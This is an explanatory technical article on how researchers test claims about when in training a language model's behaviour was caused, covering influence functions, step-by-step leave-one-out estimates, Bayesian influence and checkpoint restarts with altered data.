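# Counterfactual tests of when in training a model's behaviour was caused

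## What a claim about timing in training asserts

Researchers who study how language models learn often say when a model learned something, for example that it picked up grammar early in training, arithmetic somewhat later, and a habit of refusing harmful requests near the end. Many of these claims also name a cause, usually some text the model was training on at the time. Such a claim implies a prediction about a training run that nobody has carried out, in which that text is removed or moved earlier or later and everything else stays the same. In a counterfactual test, researchers carry out that run, or something close to it, and compare the outcome with the prediction.

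### How training proceeds

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. A language model takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The loss measures how badly it did: the lower the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. At every step the training program takes a small set of examples, the batch, and computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each parameter how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The program then moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction. In the notation of Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, the simplest version of the rule is

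$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $\ell(\theta_t, z)$ for the loss on example $z$, and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. The learning rate usually follows a schedule, with a short climb and then a long decline, so the same example can push the parameters further at one step than at another. Most language-model training uses a more elaborate rule, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each new update by them. Those averages are the optimizer state. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Large language models often get only one.

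Developers usually train models in stages. Pretraining uses a large general corpus. Fine-tuning then continues from the resulting parameters on a smaller dataset suited to a task. Post-training is the further training a developer does after pretraining, before anyone else adapts the model.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved part-way through training. With the parameters alone, a researcher can test the model as it was at that step. To continue the run exactly as it would have gone, the researcher also needs the optimizer state, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library, tells users to save the optimizer state along with the parameters. A run's curriculum is its sequence of batches, whether or not anyone designed that sequence.

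The example from here on is a small model from *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026). It has 152 million parameters and was trained for 91,553 steps on 3.0 billion tokens, half of them web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four equal parts: worked examples that write out every intermediate result, isolated sums and products, solutions in words, and short traces of computer code. Some of it chained two operations, but never an addition followed by a multiplication. The researchers reserved that order for a test of 200 problems, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. The model solved all 200 a third of the way through training and still solved them all at the end. It is natural to say that the model learned two-step arithmetic in the first third of its training, and to ask what it learned it from.

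### What adding a time changes

Data attribution assigns responsibility for something a model does to the examples it trained on. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it as estimating how the model's output would change if a training example were removed or given more or less weight. The direct method is leave-one-out retraining, in which a researcher trains on the full dataset, removes one example, trains again, and takes the difference in performance as that example's score (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*). The example's influence is the change in whatever the researcher chose to measure.

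Removing an example from the dataset tests whether it affected the model's behaviour, but not when. The influence function, the best-known shortcut for estimating the effect of such a removal, gives two copies of a text the same score wherever they fall in the run. To test a claim about timing, the experimenter removes one use of an example at one step and leaves any other copies in place.

Anyone making a claim about timing must also decide what stays the same in the second run. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that some methods assume the data is reshuffled and the model retrained, while others keep the actual run and consider how each example affected that particular model, and that papers often confuse the two. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call the second kind "single-model" attribution. A claim about one example at one step cannot be tested by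 reshuffling, because step 2,000 would no longer have the same batch or the same half-trained model.

### Four claims about the arithmetic model

Suppose a researcher holds that one worked example in the batch at step 2,000 helped the model towards its score. The run that would bear this out starts from the model as it stood just before step 2,000, leaves that example out of that batch, and repeats every later batch unchanged. Wang and colleagues, following a 2019 definition by Hara and colleagues, call the difference in final loss the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect:

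$$\ell(\theta'_T, z^{val}) - \ell(\theta_T, z^{val})$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the final model of the real run, $\theta'_T$ that of the altered run, and $z^{val}$ a test problem. The researcher was right only if the difference is positive, meaning that the model does worse without the example. Such differences are very small. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues removed 256 blocks of text at a time from a stretch of 100 steps that began shortly before their model's first correct answers, and the loss on test problems varied by only about 0.08 per cent from one removal to the next. A restart therefore has to be very exact before the effect of a single example can be distinguished from chance.

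A broader claim is that a kind of data mattered during a window of consecutive steps, for example that worked examples mattered between steps 1,500 and 2,700. To test this, the experimenter repeats the training run with other text in place of all the worked examples in that window and keeps the original batches everywhere else. This run alone shows only whether removing the examples then does harm. To show that this window in particular mattered, the experimenter must also remove them for an equally long period at another time and find less harm. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, made this comparison on a toy network that learned to tell animals from plants and then mammals from birds. They removed data points only for short periods, and the loss changed most when they did so around the peak of their own measure of influence.

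Evidence that a window of training caused a behaviour does not show which examples in that window caused it. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at a task according to the reward each one earns. Attribution scores identified the steps at which the model had trained, but could not be used to identify which attempts contained the behaviour.

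The order of the data is a separate question. The arithmetic model may have been able to use worked examples only because it had already trained on isolated sums and products. This can be tested by training a model on the same examples, each the same number of times, but with the worked examples first. If that model does equally well, the order did not matter, even if both kinds of data did. A single reordered run is not quite enough, because two random shuffles of the same data also produce somewhat different models, so the reversal has to make more difference than a shuffle does.

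Then there is the statement that the model first solved test problems at step 2,114. No altered run could make it true or false. It is a matter of record, and anyone with enough checkpoints from the original run can settle it by testing each of them. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives a formal version for abrupt changes. For a measurement $f$ and a spacing $\Delta$, the break is the step $t$ that maximises

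$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]$$

that is, the point where the curve bends upward most sharply. Every term in the formula comes from the run that actually happened. An onset becomes a counterfactual matter only when somebody adds "because of the data it was seeing then", and that addition needs the same test as any other claim about a window.

### Why onset does not date the cause

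The date of an onset depends partly on what counts as success. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues give these figures for four checkpoints. The losses were measured on eight test problems after a further 100 steps of training from each checkpoint.

| Step | Share of the run | Problems solved | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 1.6% | 0 of 200 | 0.342 |
| 2,114 | 2.3% | 17 of 200 | 0.101 |
| 2,718 | 3.0% | 89 of 200 | 0.0067 |
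| 4,530 | 4.9% | 174 of 200 | 0.00055 |

Within a single training run, the date assigned to the ability depends on the criterion. The first correct answers appear about 2 per cent of the way through, and the score becomes perfect a third of the way through.

Even the earlier date may be too late, because exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes a pass/fail score as $P\{Z > \tau\}$, the probability that some continuous score $Z$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and $Z can rise for a long time before it ever exceeds $\tau$. Suppose a full answer needs eight correct digits. A model that gets each digit right independently with probability 0.5 solves 0.4 per cent of the problems, and one with probability 0.9 solves 43 per cent. In the arithmetic run, the loss had already fallen close to the level of digit-guessing while the model still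 solved none of the 200 problems. The loss is ambiguous too, since part of its early fall presumably came from learning how an answer is laid out.

Not every sudden onset is a product of the scoring. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accept that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but cite several studies that found sharp changes in continuous measures too. Averages can also hide sudden improvements. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found such improvements by splitting a smooth overall loss curve into groups of similar examples. A behaviour also may not last after it first appears. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports behaviours that switch back and forth during pretraining, even when measured with smooth probability scores.

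A date that survives every change of measure still leaves the cause open, because earlier data may have prepared the change. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues have a striking case. They pretrained two smaller models without any arithmetic, one on web text and one on computer code, and then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model that had started on code solved 130 of the 200 problems and the other solved 26. Both learned their arithmetic during those 800 steps, so a record of onsets would point to the arithmetic data in each case, and would miss what made the difference between them. (This is one model of each kind, so the size of the gap may not be typical.)

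The effect of early data sometimes becomes visible only much later. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, mixed varying amounts of a music dataset into pretraining, then post-trained every model on the same music data until it stopped improving. The models then had almost the same loss on music, but after fine-tuning on chemistry, those with more music in their pretraining data retained more of their performance on music. Music loss measured only up to the end of post-training would therefore have shown no onset that could be dated.

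Changes inside the network can also come before changes in its behaviour. The best-studied case is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training problems, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then rather suddenly generalises. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers recovered the finished algorithm from such a network, looked for traces of it in earlier checkpoints, and found that this general solution had been developing throughout the period of poor performance. They add that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers need the finished mechanism to know what to look for.

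### Timing and dose

In the music experiment, the models trained on music in pretraining were exposed to it earlier, but they were also exposed to more of it. Timing is hard to separate from dose, the total amount of a kind of data that a model is trained on. Worked examples make up an eighth of the arithmetic model's data, about 375 million tokens. If they had been added only after a third of the run, at the same share of each batch, the model would have been trained on about 250 million. A worse result might then be due to the delay or to the missing 125 million.

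*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. The study introduced safety data, such as rewritten versions of harmful web pages and examples of refusals, at the start of a 600-billion-token pretraining run, after 20 per cent of it, or after 60 per cent. A model that starts at 60 per cent has only 240 billion tokens of training left, so it sees less of the safety data. Under ordinary sampling, the later starts often produced the safest models, so more safety data did not always make a model safer, but the design does not separate the effect of the delay from that of the smaller dose.

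Raising the share of the late data until the totals match makes the runs differ in how concentrated the data is, as well as in when it appears. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) varied both the start of a phase of specialised data, from 12 to 105 billion tokens into pretraining, and the share of that data in the mix, from 10 to 80 per cent. For computer code, the effect of raising the share reversed depending on when the phase started. At 105 billion tokens, the 80 per cent mixture did substantially worse than the 10 per cent one, so concentrating the data evidently does not make up for introducing it late.

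Feng and colleagues held the dose fixed in a further experiment, in which every model made exactly one pass through the music data and only the split between pretraining and post-training varied. Moving more of the data into pretraining raised the loss on music immediately after post-training but lowered it after the chemistry fine-tuning. So placement mattered even at a fixed dose, and whether early placement helped or hurt depended on when the researchers measured. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) also held the dose fixed, mixing extra text into reinforcement learning at an average of 0.5 per cent under four schedules: constant, growing, shrinking to zero by the end, and shrinking to zero by the midpoint. The schedule that reached zero by the midpoint gave better final accuracy on coding than constant mixing, but kept less of the improvement on held-out text.

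Early and late data differ even when the totals match. Fewer training steps separate late data from the final measurement, and if the learning rate declines over training, the model trains on late data with a lower learning rate. An experimenter can measure the model a fixed number of steps after each exposure instead of at the end. This shows how fast the model learns at different points in training, but it doesn't show how much each exposure contributes to the finished model's behaviour.

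Researchers have several ways to study what would have happened in the missing runs. They can use the update rule to calculate the effect of removing one example at one step. Checkpoint restarts change the data from a saved point onward, insertion experiments add invented facts at chosen steps, and reordering experiments present the same data in a different sequence. Studies of finished runs compare data that happened to fall at different times, without changing anything. Simulators vary the whole curriculum, using a model that needs less compute in place of the real run.

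## Why an example's effect depends on when it is seen

The influence function, a statistical formula from the 1970s, doesn't account for when in training the model used an example. Calculating the example's effect one update at a time, over an actual training run, includes the timing. The same example can then have a lasting effect at one step and almost none at another.

### The classical influence function

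Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the formula to modern machine learning. They start from parameters $\hat\theta$ at which the average loss $L$ over $n$ training examples is as low as it can be, and give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. At the new minimum the gradient of the reweighted loss must again be zero:

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta_\varepsilon, z) = 0$$

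Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ shows how fast the minimum moves, which is $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing the example amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated change in the loss on a test problem is

$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z^{val})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z)$$

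The gradient on the right is the example's pull on the finished model. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a movement of the parameters, and the gradient on the left converts the movement into a change in test loss. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the resistance of the other training examples. Where the loss is nearly flat, that resistance is small, so a weak pull moves the parameters a long way.

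The formula contains no step number, and every term in it is computed from the final parameters $\hat\theta$. Two copies of a text have the same gradient at $\hat\theta$, so they get the same score.

Under Koh and Liang's assumptions, an example's effect does not depend on when it is seen. They assume that the loss is strictly convex, shaped like a single bowl, and that training has reached the bottom, so any order of the data leads to the same final model. When they tried their formula on a simple classifier of this kind, its predictions closely matched the changes they measured after removing examples and retraining.

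Language models satisfy neither assumption, since their loss is not convex and training usually stops well short of a minimum. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on one dataset and then on another. When applied to the combined data, the formula treats the final parameters as optimal for both datasets, although the model may have forgotten part of the first.

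### Following one omission through a run

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, compared two training runs instead of two minima. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the update rule given earlier.) The second run uses the same initial parameters, batches and learning rates as the first, but leaves out one example wherever it comes up. Wang and colleagues leave out the example at a single step, which gives the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. The two definitions are the same if training makes only one pass through the data.

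Let $s$ be the step, $z^*$ the omitted example, and $d_t = \theta'_t - \theta_t$ the gap between the altered run and the real one. Before step $s$ the gap is zero. At step $s$ the altered run misses one push, so the gap is exactly that push with its sign reversed:

$$d_{s+1} = \eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z^*)$$

From then on both runs train on the same batches, but from slightly different parameters, so their gradients differ too:

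$$d_{k+1} = d_k - \eta_k \sum_{z \in B_k} \left[ \nabla \ell(\theta'_k, z) - \nabla \ell(\theta_k, z) \right]$$

As long as the runs stay close together, the summed difference in gradients is roughly the curvature times the gap. Writing $H_k$ for the Hessian of the loss on batch $k$, and $I$ for the identity matrix, this gives

$$d_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta_k H_k)\, d_k$$

Each later step multiplies the gap by one more factor of this kind. Carrying the gap to the end of the run and multiplying by the slope of the test loss there gives the estimate:

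$$\ell(\theta'_T, z^{val}) - \ell(\theta_T, z^{val}) \approx \eta_s\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z^{val})^\top \left[ \prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k) \right] \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z^*)$$

The factors for later steps stand on the left of the product. As before, a positive result means that the example helped.

The last gradient is the gradient of the example's loss for the model at step $s$. It is small if the model already predicted that text well. The learning rate $\eta_s$ scales the parameter change that the example caused, the product in brackets shows how the rest of training altered that change, and the test gradient converts what remains into a change in loss. Two copies of a text seen at different steps can therefore have different effects because the learning rate, the state of the model, and the remaining training can differ.

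Later training includes other examples with similar content. Wang and colleagues rewrote the product using a common approximation that builds each Hessian from the gradients of the examples in the batch. In their version, the more closely a later example's gradient resembles that of $z^*$, the more of the original effect it cancels. At step 2,000, the arithmetic model still had more than 360 million tokens of worked examples to train on, so one worked example at that step should have much less effect on the final model than if it had been among the last.

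### A worked case with one parameter

With a single parameter, the Hessian is one number, the curvature. If the learning rate is 0.1 and an example's gradient is 1, leaving that example out shifts the parameter by 0.1. Each later step multiplies this difference by 1 minus 0.1 times the curvature.

| Curvature | Factor per step | Gap after 5 later steps | Gap after 50 later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
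| 1 | 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | 1.01 | 0.105 | 0.164 |

With curvature 1, both runs move towards the same minimum, and after 50 steps the gap between them has almost disappeared. On a flat stretch, the gap does not shrink. With negative curvature, it grows at each step, so omitting an example early has a larger effect than omitting it late.

A real network has many directions with different curvatures. As Bae and colleagues explain, training removes a displacement along sharply curved directions and retains it along flat ones. Two parameters are enough for this to reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose omitting the example moves both parameters by 0.1, the curvature is 1 for one and 0 for the other, and the test loss has slope 1 along the curved direction and −0.5 along the flat one. Straight after the omission, the test loss is higher by 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so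 the example looks helpful. After 50 steps, the contribution from the curved direction has nearly gone and the test loss is lower by about 0.05, so the example looks harmful. Only the horizon, the number of steps between the example and the measurement, has changed.

All of this assumes that the two runs stay close. Hara and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error for convex losses, but for non-convex losses their bound grows very fast with the length of the run. Wang and colleagues proved a bound that does not depend on length, provided the learning rate shrinks in a prescribed way. The actual error may be far smaller than these bounds. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that the actual error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining. They also point out that the formula describes plain SGD, whereas most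 modern models are trained with AdamW, a more elaborate optimizer.

Hara and colleagues also checked their estimate on problems small enough to rerun training without each of 200 examples in turn. They compared the estimated and true orderings of the examples using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely. For a small neural network, their estimate averaged 0.75 on tabular data, 0.45 on text and 0.45 on images, compared with 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 for the classical formula. Following the training run therefore improved the estimated ordering on all three kinds of data, though 0.45 is still some way from a reliable ranking.

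### When timing stops mattering

The classical formula reappears if the example keeps coming back. In the one-parameter case with curvature 1, suppose the altered run leaves the example out at every step, and its gradient is 1 each time. The gaps add up to

$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.9} = 1$$

which is the gradient divided by the curvature. That is the classical formula, apart from the factor $1/n$ for how rarely one example among $n$ is drawn. The learning rate has cancelled out and so has the date of every individual use. Bae and colleagues derive the general version of this result, in which the influence function is roughly what remains of the step-by-step formula if gradients and curvature stay the same throughout training.

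Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* without assuming that the loss is shaped like a single bowl. They considered a run that draws random batches while its learning rate decays suitably, and gave one example slightly less weight whenever it came up. If the run settles into a local minimum, and some further technical conditions hold, the step-by-step estimate converges to the classical estimate plus a remainder along directions in which the loss is perfectly flat. That remainder can depend on the whole history of the run. If the run settles at a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, the step-by-step estimate grows without limit. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 0.9 late in training.

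Language model pretraining is far from meeting these conditions. Most examples appear only once, and the run stops after a fixed number of tokens whether or not the model has converged.

### Influence during a transition

Lee, Smith and colleagues study timing using singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings fit the data equally well. Bayesian learning uses a probability distribution over all possible settings, called the posterior, rather than a single set of parameters that changes step by step. The posterior gives more probability to settings with a low total loss on the data.

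For such a learner, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define the influence of example $i$ on example $j$ as the change in the expected loss on $j$ when $i$ gets slightly more weight. It equals the negative covariance of the two losses:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i, j) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

Giving example $i$ more weight shifts probability towards parameter settings with a low loss on $i$. If those settings also tend to have a low loss on $j$, the expected loss on $j$ falls. A negative value therefore means that $i$ helps with $j$, the opposite of the sign convention for removals. The formula doesn't use an inverse Hessian, so it still applies where the Hessian cannot be inverted. In well-behaved models with plenty of data, it approaches the classical formula.

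To apply the method partway through a run, Kreer and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the distribution near one checkpoint. They then take many noisy training steps around that checkpoint and record how the losses vary together. They caution that this sampling can be biased and that there is no settled way to choose the penalty's strength, which is part of the measure's definition. The measure also does not show how removing an example would change the finished model. Lee, Smith and colleagues can compute it even for an example the model has not yet trained on, to measure how much introducing that example would matter.

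Singular learning theory also describes when the posterior should jump from one kind of solution to another. Each region of parameter space has a score of approximately

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ the region's lowest average loss and $\lambda$ a measure of complexity. The region with the lowest score gets most of the probability. If a complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a $\lambda$ higher by 5, the simpler solution is ahead until about 4,170 examples, and then the complex one takes over.

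During such a transition the posterior is split between an old region $U$ and a new one $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. Lee, Smith and colleagues use a standard identity to split the covariance in the same way:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j) = \underbrace{\pi_U \mathrm{Cov}_U + \pi_V \mathrm{Cov}_V}_{\text{within phases}} + \underbrace{\pi_U \pi_V (\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V})}_{\text{between phases}}$$

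Here $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on $i$ in region $U$, and the other $\mu$ terms are defined the same way. Suppose that the covariance within each region is −0.1, so that $i$ slightly harms $j$, and that moving from $U$ to $V$ lowers the loss on $i$ by 2 and on $j$ by 1. When the split between $U$ and $V$ is 99 to 1, the between-phase term is 0.02 and $i$ still harms $j$. At an even split, the term is 0.5, the total covariance is 0.4, and $i$ helps $j$. After the transition, $i$ harms $j$ again.

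The authors predict from this that influence can change sign during training and can peak at transitions, most strongly for the examples on which the old and new solutions differ most. Neither has to happen in every case, because the within-phase term may be larger.

### A network that learns a hierarchy

Lee, Smith and colleagues tested the predictions on the toy network mentioned earlier. It has two linear layers and learns to match eight objects, such as a dog, a sparrow and a pine, to 15 features. Every training step uses all eight objects, so there is no data order, and any change in influence over time must come from the state of the network.

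The learning of this network has a known solution. It picks up the structure of the data as a set of separate patterns, and a pattern of strength $a$ in the data grows in the network as

$$g(t) = \frac{a\, e^{2at/\tau}}{e^{2at/\tau} - 1 + a/g_0}$$

from a tiny starting value $g_0$, with $\tau$ setting the timescale. This is an S-shaped curve, and a pattern twice as strong rises in roughly half the time. The division between animals and plants is the strongest pattern, so the network learns it first, then mammals and birds, then dogs and cats. Giving an object more weight changes $a$ slightly, which moves the date of the rise. The effect on the loss at a fixed step is then largest while the curve is steep, so this calculation gives peaks at transitions using ordinary gradient descent and no posterior at all.

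For the full leave-one-out test, the researchers retrained the network without the dog and tracked the loss on every other object throughout training. Early on, the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow because both are animals, but it hindered this later, while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. The Bayesian measure and the calculation from gradient descent gave similarly shaped curves. However, for the published comparison, the researchers chose the sampling settings that best matched the retraining, which weakens the Bayesian measure's agreement as evidence. They also found the pattern with a version of the classical formula, modified to make the Hessian invertible and evaluated at each checkpoint. The changes over time are therefore well supported in this network, but they are not evidence for the Bayesian explanation in particular.

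The short removals come closer to supporting a claim about a particular window of training. The researchers removed the dog for 100 steps at a time, at many points in the run, and added up the change in the loss on the cat during those steps. Removing the dog raised the loss on the cat most at around step 3,000 and lowered it most at around step 6,000, where the Bayesian measure was at its lowest and highest, respectively. The critical period came earlier for the sparrow, as expected if the network learns broad categories first.

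The experiment measured the loss during each removal, so it shows when the network was sensitive to the dog. It does not show how much each removal changed the finished network, which the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect would measure. These two quantities may differ greatly here, since the S-shaped curves all reach their full height eventually and a brief interruption would presumably just delay them.

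If an example helps at one stage of training and harms at another, methods that add up its contributions over a whole run can give a total close to zero. Lee, Smith and colleagues raise this as a possible weakness of methods that follow the training trajectory. Scores that keep each step separate do not have this problem.

### From the toy network to language models

Most of the evidence from language models is observational. Lee, Smith and colleagues measured influence at saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of public models, and found that it changed sign there too, for instance between opening and closing brackets. However, they did not retrain those models with altered data.

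One intervention tested how timing affects induction, a model's ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. The model was a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) with 3 million parameters. Every run started from the same initial parameters and used the same data order, but multiplied the loss on tokens that fit the induction pattern by four during a 500-step window placed at a different point in training. Windows in the first 1,500 steps delayed induction or prevented it from forming properly. A window at step 2,000 made little difference. Windows at steps 4,000 and 5,000 made induction appear earlier, in the best case at about step 5,000 instead of about step 7,000.

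This is good evidence that timing mattered, since the extra weighting had the same strength and length each time. The evidence for the Bayesian measure is weaker. Its value on induction tokens was falling quickly in the windows that worked, as expected, but those windows were also the closest to when the ability formed without extra weighting, so a rule of adding weight shortly before the onset would have predicted much the same result.

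The step-by-step formula comes directly from the update rule, so its weak points are the linear approximation and the choice of optimizer. The account of phase transitions also assumes that a network trained by gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner, a link that Lee, Smith and colleagues call the main theoretical gap in their work. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) give some support for this link in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. In a very small network, they found that the same special configurations of parameters governed both the posterior's transitions as data accumulated and the course of ordinary training, which they present as further evidence for a conjecture.

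Even if the conjecture is true, it cannot by itself explain the effect of data order, because a posterior depends on which examples are in the dataset but not on their order. Order affects the Bayesian measure only through the checkpoint at the centre of the sampling, which ordinary gradient descent produced.

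## Restarting a training run from a checkpoint with altered data

In a checkpoint restart, researchers carry out the altered run from a saved point, so they don't need the linear approximation that the step-by-step formula uses to estimate the outcome. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) present the method as a general recipe and try it on OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public.

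### The procedure

Take again the claim that worked examples between steps 1,500 and 2,700 helped the arithmetic model. A test would go as follows.

1. Choose the window, the alteration and the measurement in advance. Here the measurement might be the number of test problems solved at step 2,700, at step 10,000 and at the end.
2. Restore the full saved state of the run at step 1,500, including its place in the learning-rate schedule.
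3. Run a control that trains on the original batches in their original order.
4. Run the altered branch from the same state, with other text in place of the worked examples up to step 2,700 and the original batches after that.
5. Measure both branches at the same steps and take the difference.

If the optimizer's averages aren't restored, the first updates have the wrong size, and if the place in the data isn't restored, the program begins again at the first batch. Either fault is easy to miss because the control has it too, and the comparison can look valid even though neither branch continues the original run. Full restoration is feasible, at least for a small model. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues used a full saved state to finish the arithmetic model's run after it hit a time limit at step 88,788.

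A restart can only begin at a checkpoint, but researchers can make more checkpoints by replaying the original data. Nadkarni and colleagues started from public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at steps 2,000 and 3,000, and trained for 150 steps from each. For the 1-billion-parameter model, they repeated the first 10,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps.

In the main experiment, the researchers picked simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, that the model first got right at the end of a training window and still got right much later. They then restarted training from the beginning of the window, replacing every document that mentioned both the subject and the object of one of these facts, between 0.5 and 4.7 per cent of documents. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. When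 they instead replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, between 17 and 44 per cent of documents, the model did not learn the facts at all. Replacing that much data could have damaged the model generally, but its scores on all the other facts barely changed.

The researchers tested the model as soon as each window ended, so their result shows which documents helped it learn a fact by that point. Even without those documents, the finished model might have learned the fact from later text.

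### Choosing the alteration

Every available alteration changes something besides the data of interest.

| Alteration | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Delete the examples | Batches shrink or the run gets shorter, and the remaining kinds of data gain share |
| Replace them with neutral text | The model also learns from the new text |
| Reweight their loss | The size of the whole update changes, and so does the optimizer state |
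| Swap them with examples from another window | Both windows change, and the dose differs until the second one ends |
| Repeat them | The dose rises, and the repeats displace other text or lengthen the run |

Deleting the worked examples also changes how the arithmetic model trains on the rest of the data. Worked examples fill about 8 of the 64 places in each batch. If the program averages the loss over the smaller batch, each of the 56 remaining examples counts for 14 per cent more than before. If it fills the gaps by moving later examples forward, every later batch changes too.

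Replacing the removed documents keeps the batches full. Nadkarni and colleagues took their replacements from the next stretch of the original data, so the new text was at least typical of that run's data, but replacement still shifts word frequencies and subject matter. A narrower alteration is to edit the documents in place. In a second experiment, the same researchers changed the gender of stereotyped pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions. The models then showed less gender bias when identifying whom a pronoun referred to. These edits change very few words, but they add sentences that go against the stereotype as well as removing ones that fit it, so the result combines the two effects.

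Setting the weight on an example's loss to zero effectively deletes the example without leaving a gap in the training data. However, AdamW scales its updates using the squares of past gradients, as Deng and colleagues explain, so removing one example also changes the scaling of later updates, including those from unrelated text.

Swapping the order of training documents is the natural way to test timing at a fixed dose, but only if the experiment runs until both branches have trained on the same documents. Nadkarni and colleagues moved documents about certain facts from one stretch of data into the stretch before it, and the model got more of those facts right at the end of the earlier stretch. By then, however, the altered model had trained on the moved documents and the control had not yet reached them, so the gain is an effect of dose as much as of timing. To separate the two, the researchers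 would have had to continue both branches to the end of the second stretch.

Repeating even useful examples too many times can make training less effective. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues varied the number of distinct arithmetic problems while keeping the number of tokens fixed. The loss on held-out problems was 2.47 when each training problem appeared about 7 times, and 2.76 when each appeared about 173 times.

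### Random deletion as a control

A branch trained on less data may do worse because of the smaller amount of data, not because of which data was removed. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues controlled for this by deleting the same amount of data at random in the control. They continued training the arithmetic model from step 2,114, around when it first gave correct answers, using a set of 25,600 blocks of text. Each branch, including the control, omitted 3,200 blocks and trained for eight passes over the other 22,400. With nothing deleted, the control would have trained for one-seventh more steps at the same batch size. The researchers ran each branch with three seeds.

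| Deleted | Problems solved, mean | Arithmetic share of remaining data |
|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 | 50.0% |
| Worked examples | 0 | 42.9% |
| Isolated sums and products | 126 | 42.9% |
| Code traces | 139 | 42.9% |
| Solutions in words | 143.7 | 42.9% |
| Web text | 163 | 57.1% |

The random deletion matches the other branches in number of steps and amount of data, but not in the mixture of data. Deleting an arithmetic family lowers the share of arithmetic, and deleting web text raises it, so the 15 extra problems in the last row may just reflect more practice at arithmetic. The four branches that each delete an arithmetic family are better compared with each other, since they have the same mixture. Deleting the solutions in words left the model solving 143.7 problems, and deleting the worked examples left it solving none.

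That difference is too large for any adjustment for the mixture to remove. Its meaning is less clear, because the worked examples are the only family written in the format of the test. A model trained without them may still be able to do some of the arithmetic but no longer set it out as the test requires.

### The noise floor

Nadkarni and colleagues found that two runs of the control produced different models, although both started from the same state and used the same data. They attributed the difference to spreading the training over several GPUs.

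Rounding can make two otherwise identical runs differ. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100 each time, because 100.4 rounds down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) gives this variation in order as the main source of the differences. They then pass through every later update and can shrink or grow, like any other difference between two runs.

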